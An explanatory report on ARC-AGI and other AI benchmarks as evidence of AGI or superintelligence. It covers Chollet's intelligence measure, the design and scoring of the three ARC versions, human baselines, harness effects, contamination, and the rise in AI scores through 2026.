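# Whether ARC-AGI and other AI benchmarks indicate that AGI or superintelligence is near

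## What is a benchmark, and what would count as AGI or superintelligence?

A benchmark in artificial intelligence (AI) is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems with each other and often with people. ARC-AGI is a series of three benchmarks that appeared in 2019, 2025 and 2026. Their makers designed the puzzles to be easy for ordinary people but too hard for the AI systems of the time. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which loosely means AI with the breadth of ability that people have. Partly because of the name, many people treat ARC-AGI scores as signs of how close AGI is.

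In September 2026, OpenAI and the ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit that runs ARC-AGI-3, agreed on a model's score but drew different conclusions from it. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra, which scored 99.9% on the benchmark in one test set-up and 62.7% in another. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era," as Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). He had more than this one result in mind, and also stressed how well Astra operates a computer. The foundation's report, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, called the result a major milestone but added that the foundation was not claiming Astra is AGI. When it launched the benchmark, the foundation had warned that a near-perfect score would not prove that a model is AGI.

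### How a benchmark works

Intelligence and reasoning can't be measured directly, so benchmark makers measure something observable in their place. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) treats a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent a phenomenon. In GSM8K, an older mathematics benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is answering grade-school word problems, and the metric is whether the answer exactly matches the correct one. Construct validity is the degree to which the score gives evidence about the phenomenon. It is low if a model can reach the answers some other way, for instance because it has seen the same problems before.

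Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks for language models, and only 53.4% of the accompanying papers offered any evidence of construct validity, meaning that the benchmark measures what it is supposed to measure. When papers defined what they were trying to measure, 47.8% of the definitions were contested, as a definition of "intelligence" surely would be.

The metric can matter as much as the task. ARC-AGI-3 places the player in small game-like worlds, called environments, without instructions. Its scoring rule squares the ratio of human moves to AI moves (ARC Prize Foundation, *ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). A system that finishes every level in twice the human number of moves therefore scores 25%, whereas under a plain ratio it would score 50%. The percentage doesn't measure the share of levels solved.

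### Models, agents and harnesses

Most of the systems in this debate are built on a language model, a program that learns to predict text from a very large amount of it and thereby becomes able to answer questions and write code. A reasoning model is a language model that does extra computation on intermediate steps before it answers, rather than starting its answer immediately. Inside Privacy's article *International AI Safety Report 2026 examines AI capabilities risks and safeguards* describes such models as generating and comparing several outcomes before choosing one. An agent is a system that acts, observes the result and acts again, for example to play a game or operate a computer.

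A harness is the software around a model that determines its tools, its memory between steps and the form of its inputs. The harness can greatly change a score. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% on a variant of one ARC-AGI-3 environment without a harness and 97.1% with one built by researchers at Duke University. On another environment, it scored 0.0% with and without the harness. The ARC Prize Foundation took this contrast as evidence that hand-built harnesses do not carry over to environments their builders have not seen.

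ARC Prize now reports results from two set-ups, which is why Astra has two scores. The Standard harness is minimal and the same for every company's models. Between moves, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter uses context features that the model's developer designed, so the model keeps its hidden reasoning between moves and compresses long histories.

It isn't obvious which of the two scores is the model's "real" one. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a proposal from Google DeepMind, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) favour testing the whole system, including built-in tools, because that is what people will use. They concede that the intelligence attributed to a model then depends on its harness, rather as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

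### Hidden tests, human baselines and saturation

Developers train models on so much of the internet that published test items, or close copies of them, can easily end up in the training data. This is called contamination. The usual defence is to keep the real test secret. ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public environments for demonstration, 55 "semi-private" ones for testing commercial models, and 55 fully private ones for a competition. The semi-private environments are not fully private because ARC Prize has to send them to the companies' servers. In its testing policy, ARC Prize requires the companies to retain no data but acknowledges that some leakage is still possible over time.

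ARC Prize also watches the gap between public and semi-private scores for signs of exposure. This comparison only works if it is known which set is harder, and ARC Prize's published view on that has changed. In the April 2026 paper, it described the private environments as significantly more difficult, but in its current policy it describes the public ones as harder than the semi-private ones.

Even when a benchmark's test puzzles are secret, a developer can generate millions of similar ones and train a model on them, so the hidden test is no longer very new to the model. The ARC Prize Foundation believes this happened to ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, whether by accident or on purpose. As evidence, it cites the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, which used ARC's number-to-colour code (3 for green, 6 for magenta) although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the code. This is good evidence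 that the training data included ARC material, but it doesn't show how much that material raised the model's score.

A score also needs a point of comparison. For many benchmarks that is a human baseline, though only 32.4% of the papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed compared their results with one. ARC Prize reports that humans can solve 100% of ARC-AGI-3. Ten members of the public tried each environment, which qualified if at least two of them completed it, so the 100% figure does not mean that a typical person can solve every environment. The baseline for efficiency is roughly the median number of moves among the people who finished a given level, which excludes those who got stuck. An AI system that beats this baseline has outperformed a typical *successful* first-time player. That is reasonable to measure, but it differs from outperforming the average adult and falls far short of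 outperforming an expert.

Burnell and colleagues instead propose a baseline drawn from a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, tested under the same conditions as the AI. They would report the percentage of those people the system outperforms.

A benchmark is saturated when top systems score so near the maximum that it can no longer separate them or measure further improvement. ARC-AGI-1 is saturated. In the results that OpenAI published with *GPT-6 Astra*, all five models with a listed score fall between 97.5% and 98.5%. Whether such high scores mean that the systems have mastered the ability behind the test depends on the test's construct validity.

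### Rival definitions of AGI

According to Burnell and colleagues, Mark Gubrud first used the term AGI in a 1997 paper, for systems that rival or surpass the human brain and could be used almost anywhere that would otherwise need human intelligence. Shane Legg, who co-wrote the DeepMind proposal, coined it again in 2001 without knowing of Gubrud's paper. It has since become shorthand for various kinds of highly capable AI.

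ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can." Under this definition, a system that already knows a great deal is not AGI unless it can also learn new skills without much more practice than a person would need.

OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI differently, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* separates this definition into breadth across kinds of work and the autonomy to do the work without a person directing each step. Under this definition, it doesn't matter how a system acquired its skills.

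A system could meet one of these definitions without meeting the other. If a company spent heavily to train a system on every common office job, that system might satisfy OpenAI's definition. But if it still needed thousands of attempts to learn a card game that a child learns in an afternoon, it would not satisfy ARC Prize's. A system that learned quickly but could not work without supervision might satisfy ARC Prize's definition but not OpenAI's.

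Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney raised another problem with OpenAI's wording in Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here, experts disagree*. What counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward, so the threshold could move even if the AI stays the same. OpenAI has also described AGI as AI "generally smarter than humans", and Johnson asked which humans it would be smarter than, and at what.

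Other researchers base their definitions on human psychology. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult." Hendrycks and colleagues draw on a standard theory of human cognitive abilities, apply the kinds of tests psychologists give to people, and combine the results into a score on which 100% means AGI. GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model at the time, scored 57%. Burnell and colleagues prefer to profile a system across ten faculties, including memory, learning, attention and social cognition, rather than give it a single score. They argue that a system with a serious weakness in any one faculty would probably be unable to do some things that most people can do.

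In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) used several families of definition to test the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim passed under a definition based on task performance and failed under the psychometric and skill-acquisition definitions. It could not be judged under the economic definition because of a lack of evidence about AI replacing labour. One person chose the definitions and did all the scoring, and the systems have improved a good deal since, so these verdicts should not carry much weight. But the definitions still differ in what they count as AGI, and more data about a system won't resolve that difference.

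A near-perfect ARC-AGI-3 score would be fairly direct evidence of AGI under ARC Prize's definition, because the benchmark measures how much experience a system needs before it can do something new. But ARC-AGI-3 covers only small closed games with fixed rules, while the definition covers every skill people have. Under OpenAI's definition the evidence would be less direct, because someone would still have to show that quick learning in grid games goes along with competence at paid work. OpenAI's own launch results are a reason for caution, since Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of multi-step business workflows. On a ten-faculty profile, the score would be some evidence about reasoning and learning, but almost none about social cognition.

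### Superintelligence

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual field, a definition close to the one in Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* According to The Decoder, an April 2026 OpenAI policy paper defines it more specifically as AI that outperforms the smartest humans even when they have AI to help them. This is stricter than requiring AI to beat people who work alone, because an AI doesn't qualify if an expert with an AI assistant still does better.

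ARC-AGI-3 compares systems with a median player from the general public and caps the total score at 100%, so it does not test for superintelligence. A system slightly better than that player and one enormously better could get the same score.

### Three claims that people run together

Someone who hears about a result like Astra's may conclude that the system can work out unfamiliar grid games in fewer moves than most successful players, that it is generally intelligent, and that superintelligence will come soon. Each of these claims needs its own evidence.

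A benchmark can support a claim about ability if the test items were new to the system and we know which harness and human baseline were used. A claim of general intelligence also requires a definition and evidence from across the whole range that the definition covers. In Information Age, Johnson argues that a high score can establish strong performance on that benchmark but cannot by itself show that a system has entered a different category of intelligence. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales went further in the same publication, suggesting that the "general" in AGI probably means there will never be a single test for it.

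The claim that superintelligence is near is a forecast. It depends on how fast systems are improving and whether they will keep improving well past human level, and a score from one date shows neither. The forecast also doesn't have to treat AGI as a milestone. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" and prefers to talk about a "continuous ramp of superintelligence", while OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) begins its argument with the phrase "As we move toward superintelligence".

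Low scores can also mislead, by making human-level performance seem further away than it is. In March 2026 the best models scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3. That accurately reflected what they could do on the test at the time, but models reached human-level performance on it within six months.

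## What does ARC-AGI test, and why might it track general intelligence?

François Chollet introduced ARC-AGI in the last part of his paper *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), while he was working at Google. He later co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation. ARC-AGI is a set of puzzles he designed to measure how efficiently a system learns something new. Chollet thought that AI researchers were measuring the wrong thing when they built systems to beat people at board games and video games. They presented the victories as steps towards general intelligence, although none of these systems could do much besides play its game.

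### Why not just measure skill?

If a person plays chess very well, we can safely assume they are intelligent. Nobody is born knowing chess, so the player must have learned it with abilities that are also useful for other things. We can't assume the same of a machine, which may have acquired the skill without those abilities.

Chollet describes two ways developers can "buy" skill. They can write their own knowledge into the program, as IBM's engineers did with Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Or they can give the system enormous amounts of practice. OpenAI trained its system Five on 45,000 years' worth of the video game Dota 2, and it beat top human players. But within days of OpenAI letting the public play against it, people who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it.

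Chollet also imagines a program that only stores situations and the right move for each. In a new situation, it finds the most similar stored situation and makes the same move. With enough data, it could play any video game well, but it would have to start from nothing on the next game. More data would increase its skill without making it better at learning.

Psychologists distinguish crystallised ability, the knowledge and skill a person has already acquired (such as reading), from fluid ability, the capacity to reason through unfamiliar problems. Chollet designed the puzzles to test fluid ability and to require very little crystallised ability.

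### The formula

Chollet defines the intelligence of a system as its efficiency at acquiring skills over some range of tasks. In simplified form:

*intelligence = average over tasks of [ value × skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience) ]*

- *Skill* is the level of performance that the system reaches on the task. If it only sometimes reaches the required level, its score falls accordingly.
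- *Generalisation difficulty* is the share of the solution that the system can't get from what it knew at the start or from the simplest program that handles all the training examples. It is zero if that program also works on the test.
- *Priors* are the share of the solution that the system already contains before it starts on the task.
- *Experience* is the relevant information, new to the system, that it receives while learning. Repeating something it has already absorbed adds nothing.
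- *Value* is a weight for how much we care about the task. For human-like intelligence, tasks that matter to people get high weights and all others get zero.

Chollet measures these quantities using algorithmic complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. Suppose the shortest program that solves a task is 1,000 bits long, but a programmer who could copy from the untrained system would need to write only 700 bits. The system already contains the other 300 bits, so its priors for that task are 0.3. Suppose two systems both have priors of 0.3 and reach the same skill, but one needs 0.1 of experience and the other 0.5. The formula divides by priors plus experience, which is 0.4 for the first system and 0.8 for the second, so if everything else is equal, the first counts as twice as intelligent on this task.

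Nobody can calculate this number exactly for a real system, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program. Chollet presents the formula as a guide for research and says that other definitions may be equally valid. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, welcomes the definition but doubts that it captures everything people mean by intelligence. That doubt seems reasonable, because the formula counts an experienced surgeon's knowledge only as a prior, which lowers the surgeon's score on surgical tasks.

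### Core knowledge

Comparing a person with a machine is fair only if both start with similar priors. Chollet therefore limits the puzzles to "core knowledge", developmental psychology's term for the assumptions people seem to be born with. One is that the world contains objects, which hold together, continue to exist and affect each other by contact. Another is that some objects are agents with goals. The rest concern small numbers and basic geometry, such as symmetry or the difference between inside and outside. The puzzles contain no words, arrows or pictures of real things such as cats. Chollet concedes that psychologists have not settled which knowledge is innate, and that ARC may not capture it correctly.

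The 2019 paper also advises against using such a test on AI systems with more extensive priors than the test assumes. This advice applies to today's language models, which developers train on much of the internet. ARC-AGI-1 controls how many examples of each puzzle a solver sees, but it doesn't measure how much relevant knowledge the solver already had. Its score is the share of puzzles solved, which is less informative than a value of the formula would be.

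### A puzzle, step by step

Here is a simplified version of one of Chollet's example puzzles. R is a red cell, B is a blue cell and a dot is an empty cell.

```
Demonstration 1          Demonstration 2          Test
in          out          in          out          in          out
. . . . .   . . . . .    . R . . .   . . . . .    . . . . .
. . . . .   . . . . .    . . . . .   . . . . .    . . . . .
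R R . . B   . . R R B    . . . . .   . . . . .    B . . . R       ?
. . . . .   . . . . .    . . . . .   . R . . .    . . . . .
. . . . .   . . . . .    . B . . .   . B . . .    . . . . .
```

A solver has to treat the two red cells in the first demonstration as one object and notice that blue stays still while red moves without changing shape. "Red moves two cells to the right" fits the first demonstration, but in the second, red moves three cells down. "Red moves towards blue until they touch" fits both. In the test, red must therefore move three cells to the left. Neither demonstration shows that direction, so a solver that copied the demonstrated movements would fail.

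*PotARCin* (2026), a study of how reliably models can reuse the rules they infer, applies Chollet's theory to such a puzzle by treating the demonstrations as the experience and the inferred rule as the skill.

The real puzzles have 3.3 demonstrations on average, up to ten colours and grids of up to 30 by 30 cells. The solver has to choose the size of the output grid and fill in every cell, and a single wrong cell makes the answer wrong. Chollet originally allowed three tries. The 2019 set had 1,000 puzzles, of which 200 were secret, and every puzzle was meant to be unique.

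### Why such puzzles might track general intelligence

Chollet's case rests partly on ARC's resemblance to human intelligence tests. People who do well on those tests also tend to do well on a wide range of other mental tasks. Chollet adds that if a program matched human results on ARC, users could teach it many other jobs with a handful of demonstrations.

The correlation was found among people, and the chess example shows why it may not hold for machines. ARC's main advantage over chess is that developers haven't seen the test puzzles, so they can't prepare a solution to each one. This makes it harder, though not impossible, to score well through preparation alone. Chollet called the claims about what an ARC solver could do "highly speculative" and compared them to researchers' hopes for chess in the 1970s. The paper also lists as a weakness that nobody had yet established whether ARC results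 predict performance on anything else.

### What ARC-AGI-2 made harder

*ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) describes faults in the first benchmark. The winning program in a 2020 competition solved only 20% of the secret puzzles, but the teams together solved 49%. Most of the successful programs used brute-force search, trying huge numbers of combinations of simple operations until one fitted the demonstrations. The organisers had also used the same 100 secret puzzles in four competitions and given out roughly 10,000 scores on them, each of which revealed a little about the puzzles.

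ARC-AGI-2 keeps the format but combines more ideas in each puzzle. In one, the solver has to crop the grid to a framed area, rescale the coloured shapes and fit them into holes of the same form. In another, each object's position depends on where the previous one went, so the solver can't skip steps. In others, the rule depends on context. For example, shapes may stack on the left or the right depending on the colour of their outlines.

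Some puzzles also contain symbols whose meaning the solver has to work out. In one, coloured rectangles with holes serve as a key, and the solver colours the other shapes in the grid to match the rectangle with the same number of holes. Chollet and colleagues reported in 2025 that the leading AI systems had particular trouble with such improvised symbols.

ARC-AGI-2 puzzles are harder for people too. ARC Prize puts the average human time for an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle at about 30 seconds. For ARC-AGI-2, one of its papers gives 2.7 minutes and a later one gives about five.

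### A game without instructions

In both grid benchmarks, the solver receives all the relevant information at the start. Chollet already called this a limitation in 2019 and suggested a test that would let the solver ask for new examples and score it on how much feedback it needed. ARC-AGI-3 is fairly close to that idea.

The player of an *ARC-AGI-3* game sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing explains what the keys do or what counts as winning. The standard instructions tell an AI model only that it is playing a game, that its goal is to win, and how to submit a move.

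One of the public games, ls20, has seven levels. Its first level gives the player three lives, and random moves win it about once in 355 attempts. A new player would naturally start by pressing a key to see what changes. After a few moves it may be clear which part of the picture the keys control, but the player still has to guess the goal, test the guess and plan a way there. The first level of each game is deliberately easy, and later levels combine what the player has learned. The game waits for each move, so fast reactions don't help.

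The designers excluded letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go". They also treated two games as too similar if one program could solve both and was no more than half the combined length of two separate solutions. This practical test resembles Chollet's use of program length.

### How ARC-AGI-3 is scored

ARC Prize says the number of moves measures how efficiently a player turns information from the game into a working strategy, an idea it traces to Chollet's paper. The scoring rule squares the ratio of human to AI moves, so a system that takes 100 moves on a level with a human baseline of 10 scores 1%.

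This exact case wouldn't arise in ARC Prize's official runs, at least under the rules in its April 2026 paper. The organisers stop a system once it has used five times the human number of moves on a level, so a system that needed 100 moves would be cut off at 50 and score nothing. The lowest score for a completed level is 4%.

Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first makes up 1/15 of the score and the last 5/15, so a system that completes only the first four can't get more than 66.7%. A system that beats the human baseline on a level can earn up to 115% for it, which can make up for a lower score on another level, but no game score can exceed 100%. The total score is the average of all the game scores.

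Only moves that act on the game count toward a system's score. Reasoning between moves doesn't lower the score, however long it takes, and training doesn't count either. In Chollet's formula, the moves serve as a proxy for experience on the task, but the games still don't measure priors, just as the grid puzzles didn't.

When ARC Prize released the benchmark on 25 March 2026, the human baseline was the second-best of ten first-time players, as The Decoder reported, and no level could score above 100%. On 14 April, ARC Prize switched to the median player on each level and raised the level cap to 115%, according to its *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026). If an even number of people finished the level, it uses the slower of the middle two.

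ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives two reasons for the changes. On at least one level, an unlucky early choice could rule out the lowest possible number of moves, so a very fast baseline partly measured luck. And a player who easily beat the baseline on most levels could still score below 100% because of one poor level. The changes raised scores by only about half a percentage point for both people and AI. The launch slogan in ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026), "Humans score 100%. Frontier AI scores 0.26%", uses the older rule, while GPT-6 Astra's September results use the newer one.

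### What "humans score 100%" means

The human figures for the three benchmarks are not comparable. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people tried the secret ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, scoring 97% and 98% and together solving every one. Two people are too few to tell us much about the public. According to the LessWrong post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, 1,729 online workers in an independent study averaged 76% on the training puzzles and 64% on the public evaluation puzzles.

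For ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize tested 407 people in person, paying each $115 to $150 for a 90-minute session plus $5 per puzzle solved. Chollet and colleagues report that 62% of all 13,405 attempts succeeded, as did 66% of attempts at the puzzles they kept. The human score of "100%" means that at least two people solved each of the kept puzzles, but no one person is known to have solved them all.

The LessWrong post argues that even 66% is too high a baseline for the semi-private set, which ARC Prize uses to score commercial models. Its author read from a chart that, on average, about 4.8 of the nine or ten people who tried each of those puzzles solved it, which is at most 53%. But the participants had limited time and earned money per puzzle, which gave them a reason to skip the hard ones. They would probably have done better with more patience. Either way, an AI system that scored 60% on the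 semi-private set had roughly caught up with the average tester, while the leaderboard placed it 40 points behind humans.

Requiring two solvers will also let through some puzzles that most people can't solve. If only one person in ten can solve a puzzle, a random group of ten will still include at least two solvers about 26% of the time.

The human study for ARC-AGI-3 had the most participants of the three. The technical paper reports 486 people, 414 candidate games and 2,893 attempts, though ARC Prize's separate report on the study gives 458 people. Members of the public came to a testing centre in San Francisco and had one attempt at each game, which they had never seen before. ARC Prize left out the sessions of a few people who rushed through the games with little effort. Games that fewer than two people could finish went back to their designers.

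ARC Prize published individual results for the 25 public games, which add up to 145 complete solutions in 342 plays, or 42%. All ten players finished the easiest game, but only two of 14 finished one of the hardest. So most attempts by ordinary people did not complete the game, even though every game is "solvable by humans".

Neither the paper nor the report gives the average person's score under the benchmark's own rule. It would be higher than the completion rate suggests if many people did well on the early levels, and lower if they used many moves. With the help of an AI model, the LessWrong user momom2 roughly estimated from the paper's graphs that the average is between 40% and 80%. That is enough to show that 100% is well above average human performance.

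### Objections to the design

One objection is that ARC Prize looks for tasks that people find easy and current AI finds hard. Low scores at launch are then partly a result of how the organisers chose the tasks, and a different choice could have made AI look much better. ARC Prize accepts that its target moves. It says that the purpose of the series is to measure the remaining gap between AI and people, which requires new tests as AI improves, and that ["As long as that gap remains, we do not have AGI."]

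Chollet's 2019 paper also defends using people as the reference. Every intelligence, including ours, is suited to some range of tasks. People are good at finding a short route through a set of points, for example, but surprisingly bad at finding the longest one. Test designers have to pick some range, and the tasks that matter to people are the ones we know how to judge.

I think this defence rebuts the charge of unfairness, but it leaves a problem for anyone using the scores to predict AGI.

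A system that fails at something people learn easily falls short of AGI under ARC Prize's definition, but the failure doesn't show how much is missing or how long it will take to build. A later system's success shows that developers have closed the particular gap the test measured.

Another objection is that small visual puzzles are a narrow sample of thought. Aguilera Briones warns that the definition behind ARC could become so narrow that the benchmark measures skill at one class of puzzle. In Chollet and colleagues' human study of ARC-AGI-2, neither occupation nor experience with mathematics, programming or puzzles clearly predicted how well people did. They conclude that the puzzles test general problem-solving. The result suggests that the puzzles don't require specialist training, but it can't show that they measure general intelligence. That would require evidence that people's scores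 correlate with their performance on quite different tasks.

momom2 criticised the scoring of ARC-AGI-3 more sharply, calling the contrast between 100% for humans and under 1% for AI "basically p-hacking", meaning that the organisers had chosen their statistics to get a striking result. momom2 objected that the rule sets human performance at 100% by definition, squares any shortfall and gives almost no credit for being much better than people. momom2 also objected to the ban on specialised harnesses in official tests.

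ARC Prize had already given its reasons in the paper that momom2 was criticising. On harnesses, it wanted to measure the AI system rather than the ingenuity of the people who had prepared it for these games, and it expected the most general ideas from harnesses to be built into the models anyway. It argued that a plain ratio, without squaring, is too generous to wasteful play, and that the cap stops one lucky shortcut from distorting the result.

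These are sensible reasons, and ARC Prize published the rule, so calling it "p-hacking" is too harsh. But momom2 is right that the rule makes low scores hard to interpret. A system that completes the first two levels of a five-level game in three times the human number of moves scores 2.2%, even though it has clearly learned something about the game. The squaring also makes steady progress look sudden. If successive systems complete every level in four times, then twice, then exactly the human number of moves, their scores go from about 6% to 25% to 100%.

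## How did AI systems go from failing to passing ARC-AGI?

AI systems took about five years to pass ARC-AGI-1, which Chollet published in 2019. They took about five months to pass ARC-AGI-3 in one test set-up, but no model has yet reached 85% in the other. The table lists the main results. Costs are per puzzle for the first two versions and per full run for ARC-AGI-3. "Contest" means that a system ran offline, with limited computation, on secret puzzles.

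| Date | System | Version | Score | Cost | Set-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Contest winner | 1 | about 20% | – | Contest |
| 2024 | GPT-4o | 1 | 5% | – | Model alone |
| 2024 | MindsAI | 1 | 55.5% | – | Contest |
| Dec 2024 | o3 preview | 1 | 75.7% | about $200 | Less computation |
| Dec 2024 | o3 preview | 1 | 87.5% | – | 172 times as much computation |
| Apr 2025 | o3 as released | 1 | 53% | – | Medium reasoning |
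| Apr 2025 | o3 as released | 2 | about 3% | – | Medium reasoning |
| Dec 2025 | NVARC | 2 | 24% | $0.20 | Contest |
| Dec 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 2 | 37.6% | $2.20 | Model alone |
| Dec 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq | 2 | 54% | about $30 | Added software |
| Jun 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 2 | 89.2% | – | Model alone |
| Nov 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 2 | 95.8% | – | Model alone |
| Mar 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 | 0.5% | – | Official harness |
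| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 3 | 0.43% | about $10,000 | Official harness |
| 9 Jul 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 3 | 7.8% | – | Official harness |
| 24 Jul 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 3 | 30.2% | – | Official harness |
| Sep 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 3 | 62.7% | $26,098 | Standard harness |
| Sep 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 3 | 99.9% | $18,817 | Provider Adapter |

### ARC-AGI-1: five years, then two weeks

In 2020, 913 teams competed for a $20,000 prize pool. The winner scored 20% using brute-force search, which remained the usual approach for the next three years, according to *ARC-AGI-3*. Language models did worse. GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's leading models in 2024, scored 5%.

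ARC Prize offered more than $1 million in 2024, and 1,430 teams entered. The record on the secret puzzles rose from 33% to 55.5% that year, as Chollet, Knoop and colleagues reported in *ARC Prize 2024* (2024). *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) attributes the 55.5% to the team MindsAI. The contest's breakthrough technique was test-time training, in which a system briefly trains on a puzzle's own demonstrations before answering it.

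On 5 December 2024, Chollet and colleagues still described the benchmark as unbeaten. On 20 December, ARC Prize announced a breakthrough by o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI had not yet released. A preview version scored 75.7% on the semi-private puzzles, and 87.5% in a second run with 172 times as much computation. ARC Prize later estimated that even the cheaper run cost about $200 per puzzle.

The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 did much worse than the December version. ARC Prize measured 41% at its low reasoning setting and 53% at medium. OpenAI told ARC Prize that the released o3 was a different model, which used less computation and was tuned for use in products. Customers couldn't buy the December version, but commercial models have since caught up with it. In June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 98.5%, according to ARC Prize's *Results*.

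### ARC-AGI-2: from 3% to 95%

*Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recounts that when Chollet presented the o3 result, he proposed to follow ARC-AGI-1 with a "next-gen, enduring AGI benchmark" in the same format. ARC Prize announced ARC-AGI-2 on 24 March 2025. The released version of o3 scored only about 3% on it.

By December 2025, scores had risen considerably, but the cost per puzzle varied widely. ARC Prize (2025) reported that the contest winner, the team NVARC, had reached 24% for 20 cents per puzzle with a small, 4-billion-parameter model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 37.6% for $2.20 per puzzle. The highest score came from the company Poetiq, whose software makes a model repeatedly check and revise its answers. The software raised the score of Google's Gemini 3 Pro from 31% to 54%, but also raised the cost per puzzle from 81 cents to about $30.

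Six months later, ordinary commercial models had overtaken all of these. Claude Fable 5 scored 89.2% in June 2026, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol with 92.5% in July, GPT-6 with 95.0% in September and GPT-6.2 with 95.8% in November.

### ARC-AGI-3: from 0.5% to 99.9%

ARC Prize ran a preview contest in the summer of 2025 with three hidden games. The winner, from Tufa Labs, scored 12.58% with a small neural network that learned which moves would change the picture. The network mostly made trial and error more efficient. General-purpose language models scored far lower on the full benchmark when it came out in March 2026.

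The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best launch score, 0.37%, and that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.25%. After ARC Prize changed the scoring rule in April, Opus 4.6 moved ahead with 0.50%. Differences this small are weak evidence of which model was better.

The scores stayed low for a few more months. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. The GPT-5.5 run cost around $10,000, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. Opus 4.8 then reached 1.5%, according to *OpenAI GPT-5.6* by the newsletter writer Alberto. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 30.2%, within about two weeks of each other. GPT-6 Astra followed on 2 September.

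Only the strongest models have passed ARC-AGI-3. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small, released in November, scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 but 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. In ARC Prize's list of results from June to November 2026, every ARC-AGI-3 score above 11% came from an OpenAI, Google or Anthropic model.

### How long each version lasted

To compare the three versions, we define passing as scoring at least 85%. This threshold is convenient because the contests on the two grid benchmarks used it for their grand prize.

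- **ARC-AGI-1** lasted about 61 months, from November 2019 to the o3 preview in December 2024.
- **ARC-AGI-2** lasted at most 14 and a half months, from 24 March 2025 to Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026.
- **ARC-AGI-3** lasted 161 days with the Provider Adapter, from 25 March to 2 September 2026. With the Standard harness, the best score reported by early December is 81.2%, so by this definition it hasn't fallen yet.

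These intervals are an imperfect measure of how much faster AI is improving. Reasoning models didn't exist for most of ARC-AGI-1's life, whereas several companies were already improving theirs when the later versions came out. The companies also had more reason to care about the scores. During 2025, OpenAI, xAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all began to report ARC-AGI results in the documents that accompany their models. ARC-AGI-3 also measures efficiency in moves as well as success, so scoring 85% on it isn't the same achievement as solving 85% of the grid puzzles.

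### Two settings that tripled a score

GPT-5.6 Sol's low score puzzled OpenAI because the model had solved open problems in mathematics and finished the video game Pokémon FireRed. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (Bigio and Sanders, 2026) traces much of the problem to the official harness.

That harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every move but kept its earlier moves and the brief notes it had written alongside them. If Sol had considered four theories about a game and rejected three, it might have to consider all four again on the next move. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters, so on a long level Sol lost the record of how the level had begun. An ARC-AGI-3 grid has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, at most 42 past grids could fit within that limit.

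OpenAI changed two settings. One kept Sol's private reasoning between moves, and the other, called compaction, summarised the older part of a long conversation instead of deleting it. With both changes, Sol's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. Sol also finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level in the official tests.

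The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared Sol's 38.3% with Claude Opus 5's 30.2%. But OpenAI had used the public games, while ARC Prize's official scores come from the semi-private ones. With the official harness, Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones, so the comparison probably favored Sol.

OpenAI also estimated from ARC Prize's game logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. Sol scored somewhat lower than that even with both settings on, so the harness accounted for a large part of its low score, but not all of it.

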